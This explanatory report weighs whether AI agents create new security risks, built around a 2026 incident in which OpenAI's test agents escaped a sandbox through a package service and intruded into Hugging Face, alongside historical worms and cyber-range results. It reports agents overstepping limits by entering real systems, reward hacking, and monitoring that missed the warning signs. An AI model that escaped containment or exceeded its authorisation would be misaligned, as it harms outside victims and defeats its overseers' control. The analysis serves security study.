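# Whether AI systems pose new kinds of security risk, and how to attribute incidents that involve them

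## The two questions and the terms they need

In July 2026, AI systems being tested at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, gained access to the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The press described the event in two ways. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (2026) said the AI systems had broken out of a testing environment, while Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026) said people had failed to secure the systems involved.

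An intrusion is access to a computer system without its owner's permission. People used to make most of the decisions in an intrusion, either at the keyboard or beforehand, when they wrote the software. AI agents, which are language models connected to tools, now make some of those decisions during the attack. Some of these agents work for attackers. ITWeb's *Rogue AI agents spark calls for jail time* reports that the AI company Anthropic has described groups of agents that carried out reconnaissance, exploitation and data theft. Other agents, like OpenAI's, began an intrusion during their developer's own tests, without anyone directing them at the victim. The ITWeb article also cites a Vienna database of 30 incidents with autonomous agents since 2022, which include deleted files and unauthorised payments as well as intrusions.

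The first question is whether AI systems create security risks that earlier software did not. The second is how much of the outcome of an incident involving an AI system comes from the model, and how much from weak containment, monitoring or response by the people running it.

### How an intrusion proceeds

An intruder starts by looking for a way in. Often this is a vulnerability, a flaw that lets an outsider make software do something its makers did not intend. A program or input that uses the flaw is an exploit. A flaw is called a zero-day if an attacker uses it before anyone who could fix it knows about it, because defenders have had zero days to fix it. Many intrusions need no flaw. An intruder who finds a password in a public file can use it to open the account, and the same is true of an access token, a string of characters that a program sends in place of a password.

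Entry usually gives an intruder little, perhaps a limited account on one machine. The intruder therefore tries to raise privileges, which means gaining permissions the owner never meant the account to have, up to those of the administrator (called "root" on many systems), who can read and change everything. The next step is lateral movement, which means moving from the first machine to others, often with passwords or tokens found on the first. OpenAI's technical report on the July incident describes agents that went through the whole sequence, starting with an unknown flaw and some publicly exposed credentials and ending with root access on a Hugging Face server and control over a connected cluster of machines.

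Each step depends on earlier ones, so a barrier at almost any point can stop the steps after it. Arguments about cause are hard to settle because someone can nearly always name a barrier that would have worked.

### Agents, harnesses and sandboxes

A language model on its own only produces text. It becomes an agent when a program runs it in a loop with tools. The program gives the model a task and a list of tools, and the model writes, for example, a command to list the files in a folder. The program runs that command and adds the output to the model's input, and the model then writes the next command. This can go on for thousands of steps, and every step can depend on the output of the last one, including error messages.

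The word "agent" has no settled definition. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry body of large AI developers, gives a working definition of an agent as a system that uses external tools to perform goal-directed tasks for a user. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* emphasizes models that act on their own across many steps.

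The harness is the program around the model. It supplies the tools, instructions and limits, and because the agent's actions pass through it, the Frontier Model Forum regards it as a natural place to log, check and block them. The same model in two different harnesses makes two rather different agents. For this reason, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) considers whole AI systems, including their tools and interfaces, rather than the model alone.

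A sandbox is a computing environment meant to keep whatever runs inside it away from other systems. The Frontier Model Forum classes sandboxing as a deterministic control, because a rule that blocks network traffic does not depend on how the model reasons or what it writes. A classifier, a second model trained to flag dangerous activity, is a probabilistic control and catches only some cases. The blocking rule can still fail if the software that enforces it has flaws, and few useful sandboxes are completely sealed. Some agents in OpenAI's sandbox had to install software packages, so the company gave them an internal service that fetched packages from outside, and agents got out through that service.

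Before releasing a model, developers test how well it can hack, often with its safeguards off. These safeguards are the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests, the classifiers that monitor its output, and the instructions that restrict it. OpenAI was running a benchmark called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can turn a vulnerability into a working exploit. If a model refuses the exercise, it scores zero, and the developer doesn't learn what it could do for someone who had bypassed the refusal. OpenAI says it tests this way to learn a model's maximum capability so that it can design safeguards to match. Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI cybersecurity at Meta, called the practice "totally normal" in Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*.

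Turning the safeguards off adds risk because safety then depends on the sandbox, the people watching, and whatever restraint the model has left. Ram Varadarajan, chief executive of the security company Acalvio, told Axios that the environment becomes the vulnerability when a test depends entirely on it holding.

### Three meanings of attribution

Security specialists usually use "attribution" to mean identifying who acted. For the July intrusion, this took a few days. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, and on July 20 the two companies found that they had been tracing the same stolen credentials.

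Causal attribution means identifying the factors that produced an incident. Knowing whose agents carried it out is not enough to do this, and the argument over the Hugging Face case only began once everyone knew whose agents were involved.

The word can also mean responsibility for the harm, legal or otherwise. For example, ITWeb reports that Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, who has subpoenaed OpenAI, said developers have a "moral and legal responsibility" to ensure their models do not carry out or enable cyberattacks.

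Contributing to an incident is different from being answerable for it. The agents escaped OpenAI's sandbox through a flaw in another company's package software. That flaw is part of the cause, but it does not by itself make the software's maker answerable for what OpenAI's agents did with it. A developer may also have to answer for an incident in which the model's conduct was the largest single factor. How much to attribute to the model and how much to operations is a question about cause, so evidence about blame or identity can help answer it only indirectly.

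### Five candidate causes

The candidates are easiest to tell apart by asking what would have had to be different for the incident not to happen.

| Cause | What it covers | The incident fails to happen if |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | What the model can do when it tries | a less skilled model makes the same attempt and gets nowhere |
| Propensity | How often the model does a thing unasked, in a given setting | an equally skilled model meets the same opening and leaves it alone |
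| Containment | The technical barriers that limit what the agent can reach | the model makes the same attempt and the barrier holds |
| Monitoring | The watching of an agent's actions or reasoning | someone notices while there is still time to step in |
| Response | What people do once they have noticed | the people who see the alert stop the run |

A fault in containment, monitoring or response is an operational failure. Monitoring and response can fail separately. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had "missed and failed to act on" warning signs, which describes a monitoring failure and a response failure. By OpenAI's account, a monitoring tool raised an alert in late June, staff traced it to a test, and the on-call team advised that the test did not need to stop. Better detection would not have changed that decision. Stephen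 Casper of Harvard's Kennedy School pointed to a monitoring fault. He told Scientific American that OpenAI had apparently lacked a check on an agent's full sequence of actions, as opposed to each action by itself, and that such a check should be standard.

OpenAI's plan after the incident uses a different division, with four parts: containment, monitoring, incident response, and "alignment", meaning work on what a model is disposed to do, which this report calls propensity. The plan has no separate part for capability, which is unsurprising, since capability is what the company is trying to build. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI and critical infrastructure from Australia's science agency CSIRO, uses five dimensions of risk. Two of them, capability and response capacity, correspond closely to the causes of the same name above. Another, control authority,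 covers both lost human oversight and misaligned objectives, so it overlaps with both monitoring and propensity. The survey also includes the ways attackers compromise an AI system through its data or suppliers, which matter a good deal for a power grid but less for an agent that starts an intrusion by itself.

Several of the five usually have to be present together, so an incident may have no single cause. Working out how much each joint cause contributed takes formal methods such as fault trees, which are diagrams of how smaller failures combine into a large one.

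### Propensity, the cause that "model or operations" hides

Attributing an incident that involves an AI model requires asking whether the model should have attempted the hack at all, as well as how skilled it was. In public argument, the first question often gets skipped, because people tend to blame either the model or the company's operations, and take blaming the model to mean that it was frighteningly skilled. A sceptic who shows that the hacking techniques were ordinary then concludes that the model was not the problem and attributes the whole incident to operations.

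Propensity is a property of a model that is distinct from skill, because two equally skilled models can differ in it. An excellent hacker could always stay within its assignment, while a mediocre one could probe every boundary it meets.

Infosecurity Magazine's *The Next AI Safety Challenge Isn't Intelligence, it's Authority* contrasts incidents involving models from Anthropic and OpenAI. A configuration error had exposed real systems to Anthropic's model, which took them for part of the exercise. OpenAI's model "appears to have recognised the boundary" and treated it as an obstacle. Both models entered real computers without authorisation. On this reading, telling Anthropic's model plainly which systems were real might have prevented the intrusion, whereas OpenAI's model had the relevant information and went ahead. This reading depends on how each model understood its situation, which is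 harder to establish than what it did.

After the incident, OpenAI also built an evaluation of how often a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym. It found that the rate "can drop over 100x" when the model runs with ChatGPT's production harness and system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives it). If that holds up, a model's conduct can change enormously without any change to the model itself. The figure is OpenAI's own, and "can" suggests the favourable end of a range. The different harness may also remove tools, in which case part of the drop would reflect less opportunity rather than less inclination. Still, the result is a good reason to define propensity relative to a setting.

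The developer is still responsible, because a model's propensity results from decisions people made before anyone chose the firewall settings. Justin Cappos, a professor at New York University, argues in NYU Tandon's *What Went Wrong* that models will pursue an assigned goal by any available means unless explicitly trained otherwise. OpenAI reports that some of its training had rewarded reward hacking, which is earning a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend.

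### Three tests of "categorically new"

People who call these risks new mean different things by it, and some disputes dissolve once they say which. The following tests are a working device and not an established standard. A risk is categorically new in one of three senses if:

1. no earlier software had the property in question;
2. a defence that worked against earlier software now fails in principle, and not only more often;
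3. investigators and courts cannot apply the usual ways of assigning cause or responsibility.

The test of properties excludes doing a familiar thing faster or more cheaply, however much harm the speed does.

Applying the test of defences means identifying the assumption a defence rests on. If a lock fails more often because more people are trying it, a stronger lock restores the earlier level of protection. But a defence that works only because intruders tire, or can attend to only one thing at a time, won't stop an intruder without those limits. OpenAI makes a claim of this type when it advises organisations to stop assuming that sophisticated operations need continuous human direction. Thapa and colleagues list further assumptions that they think advanced AI challenges, including bounded behaviour, segmented networks and human-paced decisions. The test is met only if AI defeats an assumption,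 which is a stronger claim than that AI challenges it.

The test of responsibility needs similar care. Jackson and colleagues observe that the standard catalogues of attack techniques are based on human-driven threats and do not cover AI systems as autonomous attackers. Adding an entry for such attackers may be enough to close that gap.

A risk that is new in none of these senses can still be the most serious one a company faces. Novelty also doesn't establish what caused an incident, because an agent with an unprecedented ability may escape through a weakness that any human intruder could have exploited.

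### The main positions

Many security practitioners see the risks from AI systems as a continuation of older ones. The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind* reports that researchers who studied Hugging Face's timeline of the attack called the techniques old, the kind any capable human team of testers would use. In Axios' *AI agents have a history of escaping tests* (2026), Evan Peña of the start-up Armadin recalled an agent that tried to break out of its virtual machine during a basic exercise. TechRadar's *AI agents don’t create new risk. They inherit it*, by the marketing chief of the security vendor Mimecast, treats agents inside a company as a faster version of the old problem of insider risk.

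Others blame operational failure. In *Did OpenAI’s New Model Go Rogue?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport finds sloppiness at OpenAI rather than a rogue agent or a surprising capability. The Week's *Rogue AI* quotes a TechCrunch reporter who called it a "very human mistake". A separate group of incidents at four developers came from tests run by Dan Lahav's firm, Irregular. Lahav blames a configuration error for those incidents and denies that the models subverted any safeguards, according to Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*.

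Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, told Scientific American that "rogue" fits the model's conduct if the word means behaviour far outside what OpenAI intended and doesn't imply a malicious goal. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, rejects the word in the same article, saying that the agent did what it was asked to do, and cheated.

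Saxe argues that the change is in capability, since models are now strong enough for a failed test to spill into real systems. The Frontier Model Forum goes further, describing "a new class of security challenges", but keeps established security practices at the centre of the defence. OpenAI calls the July incident a "critical shift in the security landscape" and also says that groups of attacking agents "do not rewrite the rules of security intrusions".

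The security technologist Bruce Schneier (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*, takes a position between these. He thinks the incident was a major security failure that OpenAI turned into a publicity opportunity, but that its implications are real and reach well beyond OpenAI.

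## What earlier software could already do

Many properties that people now call new in AI agents appeared in ordinary programs long ago. Alan Woodward, the Surrey professor who rejects the word "rogue", told Scientific American that OpenAI's agent did not invent a wholly new hacking method in July. It stood out to him because it combined several flaws and kept pursuing its objective into a live system. Whether even that is new depends on what worms, scanners and automatic bug-finders could do before anyone connected a language model to tools.

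### The Morris worm

A worm is a program that runs by itself and copies itself to other machines. Researchers at Xerox PARC, a laboratory in California, built worms between 1979 and 1981 to do useful work across a network. *The Internet Worm Program* (Spafford, 1988) reports that a few escaped during tests. OpenAI's agents escaped their developers' tests some 45 years later.

On the evening of 2 November 1988, Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm onto the internet. He meant only to gauge the size of the network, according to *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026), a commentary from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. Spafford, a computer scientist at Purdue, studied reverse-engineered copies of the code and found that the worm wrote no files except to install itself and sent out nothing except more copies. He judged it "benign in intent",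 but it brought machines to a standstill, and a court later convicted Morris.

The worm collected the names of other machines from the one it was on, shuffled them, and tried up to three ways into each:

1. It tried rsh, a service for running commands on another machine, which asks for no password where two machines trust each other.
2. It sent 536 bytes to the finger service, which gave out information about users. The service's programmers had put no limit on the length of its input, so the excess overwrote part of the memory, and the machine ran instructions that the worm had placed there.
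3. It connected to the mail program, sendmail, and used a debugging option that accepted commands in place of a recipient's address. Many vendors and administrators had left the option in.

Between attempts to break into other machines, the Morris worm guessed passwords. It started with obvious ones, such as the account's name spelled backwards, then tried a built-in list of 432 words, and finally the machine's dictionary. It tried each password it found on that user's accounts on other machines.

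Morris had foreseen that copies might pile up on one machine, so he wrote a check to prevent it. Each new copy tried to connect to a fixed port, a numbered channel, on its own machine, where any copy already running would answer. If one answered, one of the two, picked at random, would quit. An administrator could have used this against the worm by running a fake copy that always answered, so Morris made one copy in seven skip the check and never quit.

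Court documents describe the rule slightly differently. In eWeek's *Who Let The Worms Out?*, which follows them, the worm first checked whether a machine already had a copy and duplicated itself at every seventh "yes". Spafford's version is the better guide to what happened because it comes from the code. In his version, the copy arrived first and checked afterwards. Both accounts give the same motive for the exception.

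Even if only one in seven new copies never quit, their number could grow quickly. Each new copy built its own list of targets from scratch, with no record of which machines other copies had already infected, and Spafford found that a copy would probably infect another local machine on every pass through its main loop. Suppose there are seven copies that never quit, each infects one neighbour per pass, and all but one in seven of the new copies quit at once. After one pass there are eight copies. The number doubles in a little over five passes and exceeds 5,000 after fifty, if the copies can still find neighbours to infect.

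A copy that lost the draw made things worse by working partway through the 432-word list before quitting. Any copy that ran for more than 12 hours also erased its record of the machines it had infected, so it could try to infect them again. Some computers became so loaded that they could do no other work, and others failed when they ran out of room for new processes.

The internet then had about 60,000 host computers, according to *With Microscope and Tweezers* (Eichin and Rochlis, 1989), and the Morris worm is usually estimated to have reached 6,000 of them. *The Morris Worm* (Orman, 2003) gives the share reached as "at least one computer in 20".

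The worm's limits matter as much for the comparison as its reach. Computer scientists at Berkeley published a first set of countermeasures in under 12 hours, Purdue found another that evening, and patches then closed the holes. The worm had only three ways to break in and could not try others. Its attack on the finger service carried instructions for VAX computers only. On a Sun machine, those instructions crashed the service, and the worm moved on to the next item on its list. A human intruder who saw that crash could have rewritten the instructions for the Sun.

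Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity director of the US National Security Agency, has called the Hugging Face intrusion the "most consequential hack" since the Morris worm, according to the Foundation for American Innovation. The think tank regards both as "normal accidents", the sociologist Charles Perrow's term for failures that complex systems produce however well people run them. The comparison works well for the accidents, since in both cases an experiment reached strangers' computers, but less well for the mechanism. Azhar (2026), in *AI doesn’t need a mind to run amok*, also starts from Morris, but he stresses that today's models can search and recombine what people know about networks and act on it with "something akin to discretion". The worm had only the methods Morris had written into it.

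### Isolated networks and unintended victims

Some organisations keep their most sensitive computers off the internet, a separation called an air gap. Stuxnet, a worm that security researchers discovered in 2010, crossed an air gap on USB sticks and damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Press reports attribute the worm to the United States and Israel, neither of which has acknowledged it. Opening a stick's folder was enough to infect a computer, because the worm exploited a flaw in how Windows displayed shortcut icons, one of four zero-days it used.

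Stuxnet's developers could not count on sending it orders across the air gap, so they put the whole attack into the program. It looked for certain Siemens controllers running specific motor drives at specific speeds. When it found them, it changed the speeds and hid the change from the plant's operators. On other computers it did little except spread. By September 2010, the security company Symantec had counted roughly 100,000 infected computers, many of them outside Iran.

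NotPetya did far more harm to bystanders. In June 2017 attackers hid malicious code in an update to a tax program that many businesses in Ukraine used. The US and British governments identified the attackers as the Russian military. The code spread by itself, both by exploiting a Windows flaw for which Microsoft had already issued a patch and by taking passwords from the memory of infected machines and using them on others. A company could therefore lose a fully patched computer if an unpatched one held an administrator's password in memory. The code damaged the worldwide networks of multinational companies with offices in Ukraine, including the shipping line Maersk and the drug maker Merck. It also hit computers at Rosneft, Russia's state oil company. The White House later put the total damage at more than $10 billion.

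Neither case required anything like intelligence in the software. People who had studied the target chose the routes in advance, and the programs followed those routes into places their authors had not picked. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, had to discover during the run that the service supplying their software packages offered a way out.

### Expert skill for beginners

In April 1995 the security researchers Dan Farmer and Wietse Venema released SATAN, the Security Administrator Tool for Analyzing Networks. It scanned a network for known weaknesses, listed them in a web browser, and explained each one and how to fix it. Critics objected that anyone who could use a browser could now survey a stranger's network as well as an expert could. Farmer and his employer, Silicon Graphics, parted ways shortly before the release. Farmer and Venema replied to the critics that skilled intruders already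 had such tools but most administrators did not. The wave of break-ins that critics had predicted did not happen, and defenders soon had programs that recognised SATAN's scans.

SATAN could find weaknesses but not exploit them. Metasploit, which H. D. Moore released in 2003, could do the break-in as well. It is a library of ready-made exploits with a common interface. The user picks an exploit, enters the target's address, and picks a payload, which is the code to run once inside. Because the exploit and the payload are separate parts, every new exploit works with many existing payloads. People who couldn't write an exploit could now run one, which revived the 1995 argument over SATAN. Professional testers and criminals have both used Metasploit ever since.

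Software has let novices use experts' attack techniques for decades, and defenders have coped with it. But it could only help with the exploits in its catalogue. If one failed against an unusual configuration, the novice needed an expert again.

### Software that finds and exploits flaws

A fuzzer feeds a program large amounts of random or altered input and records what makes it crash. A crash often indicates a memory error like the one Morris exploited in the finger service. Barton Miller, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, assigned the idea as a student project in the autumn of 1988, and his group crashed between a quarter and a third of the Unix utilities they tested by feeding them random characters. Later fuzzers, such as AFL (2013), keep any input that makes the program run code that earlier inputs did not reach, and then vary that input further. This lets them reach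 deeper into a program without any model of its purpose.

Turning a crash into an exploit used to take a person. In August 2016, DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the Cyber Grand Challenge to see whether machines could do the whole job. Seven computer systems competed in Las Vegas with no human help. They found flaws in programs that were new to them, wrote working exploits against their rivals' copies and patched their own. Mayhem, built by the Carnegie Mellon University spin-off ForAllSecure, won two million dollars. It then competed against human teams at the DEF CON hacker conference and came last.

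DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge is the closest precedent for what ExploitGym measures, and it predates the language models in today's agents. The contest's environment was much simpler than a real network. Its programs ran on a stripped-down operating system with seven system calls (the requests a program can make to the operating system), while Linux has hundreds. Competitors did not have to choose a victim, notice a password in a file or decide which machine to enter next.

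### Cohen's proof that no program can detect every virus

People sometimes argue that AI is new because nobody can establish beforehand what it will do. A proof from 1984 shows that this was already true of ordinary programs. Fred Cohen, then at the University of Southern California, defined a virus as a program that can infect other programs by altering them to include a copy of itself, possibly a changed one. Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, then asked whether a detector could tell every virus from every harmless program. The argument runs as follows:

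1. Suppose that such a detector exists, and call it D. It examines any program and answers "virus" or "not a virus", and it is never wrong.
2. Write a program, CV, that contains D and runs it on CV itself.
3. Write CV so that it infects other programs if D answers "not a virus", and infects nothing if D answers "virus".
4. Suppose D answers "virus". Then CV infects nothing, so it is not a virus, and D is wrong.
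5. Suppose D answers "not a virus". Then CV infects other programs, so it is a virus, and D is wrong again.
6. D is wrong in both cases, which contradicts the first step. No such detector can exist.

Watching what a program does, instead of examining its text, doesn't make perfect virus detection possible. Cohen points out that a compiler, a program that translates source code into runnable form, fits his definition of a virus when it compiles a new version of itself. Whether it does so depends on its input, so judging its behaviour requires judging the input by its appearance, which the proof shows can't be done perfectly.

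Cohen says that any particular virus can be caught despite this result. If a virus marks infected files with the line 1234567, a checker can refuse to run files that begin with that line. This works until the attacker changes the mark to 123456. Cohen suggests accepting some false alarms and misses to catch many viruses. In *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, Evans (2017) likewise writes that "impossible doesn't mean hopeless" and recommends aiming for what works well in practice.

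The proof shows that unpredictability in principle is as old as general-purpose computing, so it is not new with AI. But the proof does not show how hard a given program is to predict, and AI could still be new in that respect. Spafford could read the worm's code and work out what it would do on a machine it had not reached, and he even found a programming mistake that was harmless only by luck. Nobody can yet read the billions of numbers that make up a language model in that way.

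Cohen also described a defence against a rigged compiler that recognises a computer's login program and slips a back door into it. His solution was to write a login program so unlike the original that the "best AI program of the day" could not recognise it in the time available. This defence relies on the limits of AI, so it has become weaker as AI has improved.

### Agents that left their tests before 2026

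Security companies have for years built software that automatically attacks their customers' networks to test them, and some of these companies' founders were unimpressed by the news from OpenAI. Snehal Antani, chief executive of Horizon3.ai, told Axios that his team had seen similar breakouts in 2019. His co-founder, Anthony Pillitiere, was running a prototype on his home network when it found the administration page of a sound card, searched the web for the default password and logged in. A misconfigured firewall then let it move beyond his network and start scanning other systems. Antani said the frontier labs' "fear-mongering" was causing a "collective eye roll" among practitioners.

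Axios does not describe how the prototype worked, but unlike today's agents, it almost certainly did not rely on a language model. The best-known language model of 2019, OpenAI's GPT-2, could continue a passage of text but could not reliably carry out an instruction. The prototype may instead have used hand-written rules that chose each step based on what the previous one had found. Such rules could produce everything in the story. A programmer can write code in advance that looks up a device's default password and tries it, and a scanner that reaches an open firewall will keep scanning.

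The account also comes from Horizon3 itself, seven years after the event, and the company sells automated attack testing. If accurate, it is good evidence that automated attackers crossed boundaries by accident before 2026 and that a faulty firewall was enough to let them, but weak evidence that they did what OpenAI's agents did. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, whose author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, calls the Hugging Face attack the first publicly known case of an autonomous AI system designing and successfully carrying out an attack of that kind. Horizon3's account does not contradict this, because the prototype is not reported to have broken into anyone else's computers.

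Evan Peña's agent at Armadin, the one that tried to leave its virtual machine, is a closer match. It had reasoned that the "flag", a hidden string that proves success in a hacking exercise, might be on the system behind the machine. Armadin had to add guardrails and rules of engagement, and Peña said the agent would "want to win at all costs". But an agent that reasons like this is presumably built on a language model, so it is an early example of the new behaviour and can't show that older software behaved the same way.

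### "AI as normal technology" and its critics

*AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, makes the best-known general case that AI is continuous with earlier technology. In it, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI belongs with electricity and the internet, which transformed society but which they still consider "normal" technologies. They expect the economic effects to take decades, because companies must build products and reorganise work before a new capability changes much. They also regard AI as a tool that people can keep control of without technical breakthroughs or drastic policies.

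Slow adoption by companies does not slow an intruder, as Kapoor and Narayanan accept in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a May 2026 essay in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*. Their argument about misuse depends instead on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a given capability, and on resilience, society's ability to withstand attacks. They prefer resilience to nonproliferation, which would keep dangerous models out of most people's hands. They point out that nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, whereas AI has no such physical bottleneck, and that rivals can match the leading models within months. Narayanan, in slides for a talk also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, adds that nonproliferation makes shocks more sudden when they come.

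The May essay replied to *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), in which the journalist Derek Thompson asked whether AI is normal. Thompson agrees with the essay's position on jobs but disagrees about danger. In the essay's summary, he considers AI abnormal because its risks are emergent and unknown even to its developers, and he thinks this justifies the government in keeping some products off the market.

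Thompson's reply is the strongest on security, and the history of earlier software supports it. Morris had written every route his worm could take, though he misjudged how fast the copies would multiply. The agencies behind Stuxnet knew what kinds of attack it contained without running a benchmark. OpenAI, by contrast, was running ExploitGym because it did not know how well its models could hack. Kapoor and Narayanan may well be right that restricting models would cost a lot and not fully work, but that point, like much of their answer, concerns the remedy and does not show that the risk is an old one.

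The summer's incidents brought their view somewhat closer to his. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, published in their newsletter in September 2026, they concede that they paid too little attention to risks during development and testing, and that they were too confident companies would take basic precautions. They also say they underestimated how uneven AI's abilities are, and so how quickly its hacking skills could improve. They now think it plausible that agents will upset the balance between attackers and defenders, though they add that most cybercriminals are low-tech and that making money from a break-in is the hard part.

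They also disagree with the practitioners who see only neglected basics. They argue that known techniques would have prevented the Hugging Face intrusion, but that keeping control of more capable agents takes more than applying 30-year-old security methods. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers who analysed the intrusion also expect that better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents improve.

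AI as Normal Technology still defends one kind of continuity, which is that problems give warning before they cause serious harm. Agents' misconduct became public while they were far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their traces, and the public reacted fiercely. This could all be true even of a technology with properties that no worm ever had. It also describes the agents of 2026, and better models may hide their traces better.

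The following table sets the properties against their precedents.

| Property | Closest precedent in earlier software | What the precedent lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Spreads without direction, beyond its author's intent | Morris worm (1988) | Nothing |
| Escapes from its developer's test | Xerox PARC worms (1979–81); Horizon3's prototype (2019), by the company's account | Nothing, if escape alone is the property |
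| Crosses into an isolated network | Stuxnet (2010) | A route that the software found for itself |
| Harms unintended victims on a large scale | NotPetya (2017) | Nothing |
| Gives beginners expert techniques | SATAN (1995), Metasploit (2003) | Help when the ready-made technique fails |
| Finds unknown flaws and writes exploits unaided | Fuzzers (1988 onwards), Cyber Grand Challenge (2016) | Real operating systems and networks |
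| Coordinates with copies of itself | Morris worm, whose copies settled which would quit | Any exchange beyond one fixed question |
| Defies perfect prediction in principle | Every general-purpose program (Cohen's proof, 1984) | Nothing |
| Devises a new step, which nobody wrote, when its planned route fails | None among these cases | |
| Breaks into an outside system as a means to an unrelated task | None among these cases | |
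| Has attack skills its own developer must test to discover | None among these cases | |

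## What AI agents add to an intrusion

AI agents can devise steps that nobody wrote for them, which no worm, scanner or bug-finder of earlier decades could do. Most of what agents add to an intrusion follows from this ability.

### A script and an agent meet the same obstacle

A script carries out steps its author wrote beforehand. It can do one thing if a password works and another if it doesn't, but the author wrote both branches. An agent starts from a goal and can keep, change or drop its plan after each result.

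Suppose a company sets up a small practice network where the exercise is to fetch a file called prize.txt from the file server. A script and an AI agent start at the same desk computer with the same plan: connect to the server, log in with the training password, and copy the file. The login fails with a message that this account may log in only from the print room.

The script compares the reply with those its author listed. For "wrong password" it would try another password, and for "server busy" it would wait. It has no entry for this reply, so it records a failure and stops. The agent goes on:

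1. It guesses that a computer in the print room would accept the same password.
2. It tries one, which refuses, so it drops the idea.
3. It lists what else it can reach from the desk computer and finds a shared folder of nightly backups.
4. It guesses that the backups cover the file server, looks, and finds last night's copy of prize.txt.
5. It copies the file and reports where it found it.

The script's author could add a branch for the print-room reply afterwards, and the script would then do as well as the agent, but the agent didn't need the author to foresee the reply. The same flexibility lets an agent spend hours and a good deal of money on a bad guess, or do something that whoever set the exercise may not have wanted, such as reading the backups.

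Models have often struggled to carry out such a sequence, so the testing firm Irregular, led by Dan Lahav, built *CyScenarioBench*, a benchmark of whole attack scenarios. *CyScenarioBench* reports that models commonly do well on single tasks but fail when they have to order the tasks, follow a branch or repair their own errors. A test of what agents add to an intrusion therefore has to involve a long sequence of tasks.

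### Simulated company networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, builds simulated networks called cyber ranges. One of them, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a company network of about 20 machines in four sections. The agent starts inside the network without passwords. It has to explore the network, steal credentials, move between machines, reverse-engineer a program, and copy sensitive data out of a protected database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) divides the attack into 32 steps grouped into nine milestones, which agents attempt using a simple loop and a standard set of hacking tools. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the attack.

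In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 of the attack's 32 steps. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, averaged 22 and was the first model to finish the whole attack, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes), and progress had not levelled off at that limit.

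AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports 6 successes in 10 attempts for a later checkpoint, or saved version, of Mythos Preview. With so few attempts, chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide more than a third of the time if the two checkpoints were equally good. The later checkpoint also solved Cooling Tower, a range built around industrial control systems, in 3 of 10 attempts. This is better evidence of improvement, because the earlier one had got stuck in the office part of that network. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, and in 3 of 10 in AISI's later count. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 came close to completing the full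 simulation by summer.

On 1 December 2026, AISI published results from a harder range, Zero Energy, which, unlike The Last Ones, has no planted route for the agent to find. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a fictional research company with separate Windows systems for its corporate, management and research work. Its internal traffic is signed or encrypted, and software on its machines blocks suspicious programs. The agent started with a Linux machine and no passwords for the company's systems. Its only objective was to obtain the scrambled form of the research administrator's password, and AISI did not tell it how.

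*OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* (Mathur) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs. The fastest run took five hours, which is the time headlines gave. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

| AISI range | Model | Runs that reached the goal |
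|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | None (16 of 32 steps on average) |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | 3 of 10 (22 steps on average) |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later checkpoint | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10, later 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, later checkpoint | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
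| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

AISI had spent five months on Zero Energy and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The models' methods also surprised the testers. AISI says the models formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, which no model had done on an earlier range. This resembles the practice-network example, but the problem was far harder.

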